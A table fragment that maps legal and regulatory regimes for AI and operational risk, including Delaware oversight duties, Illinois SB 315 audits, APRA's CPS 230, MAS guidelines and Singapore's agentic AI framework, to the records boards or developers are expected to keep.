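| Good-faith oversight | Delaware case law | Minutes of regular discussion, warnings that reached directors, and what they decided |
| Annual independent audit (Illinois SB 315) | State legislation for large developers, from 2028 | The auditor's full report, any refused requests, and dated repairs |
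| Operational risk (CPS 230) | Binding on APRA-regulated institutions | Tolerances the board approved, results of control tests, and notices to APRA |
| AI risk guidelines (MAS) | Proposed guidance for financial institutions | A current list of agents, their ranking, and board papers on their results |
| Framework for agentic AI (Singapore) | Voluntary guidance | The direction, records of human approvals, and tests repeated after launch |
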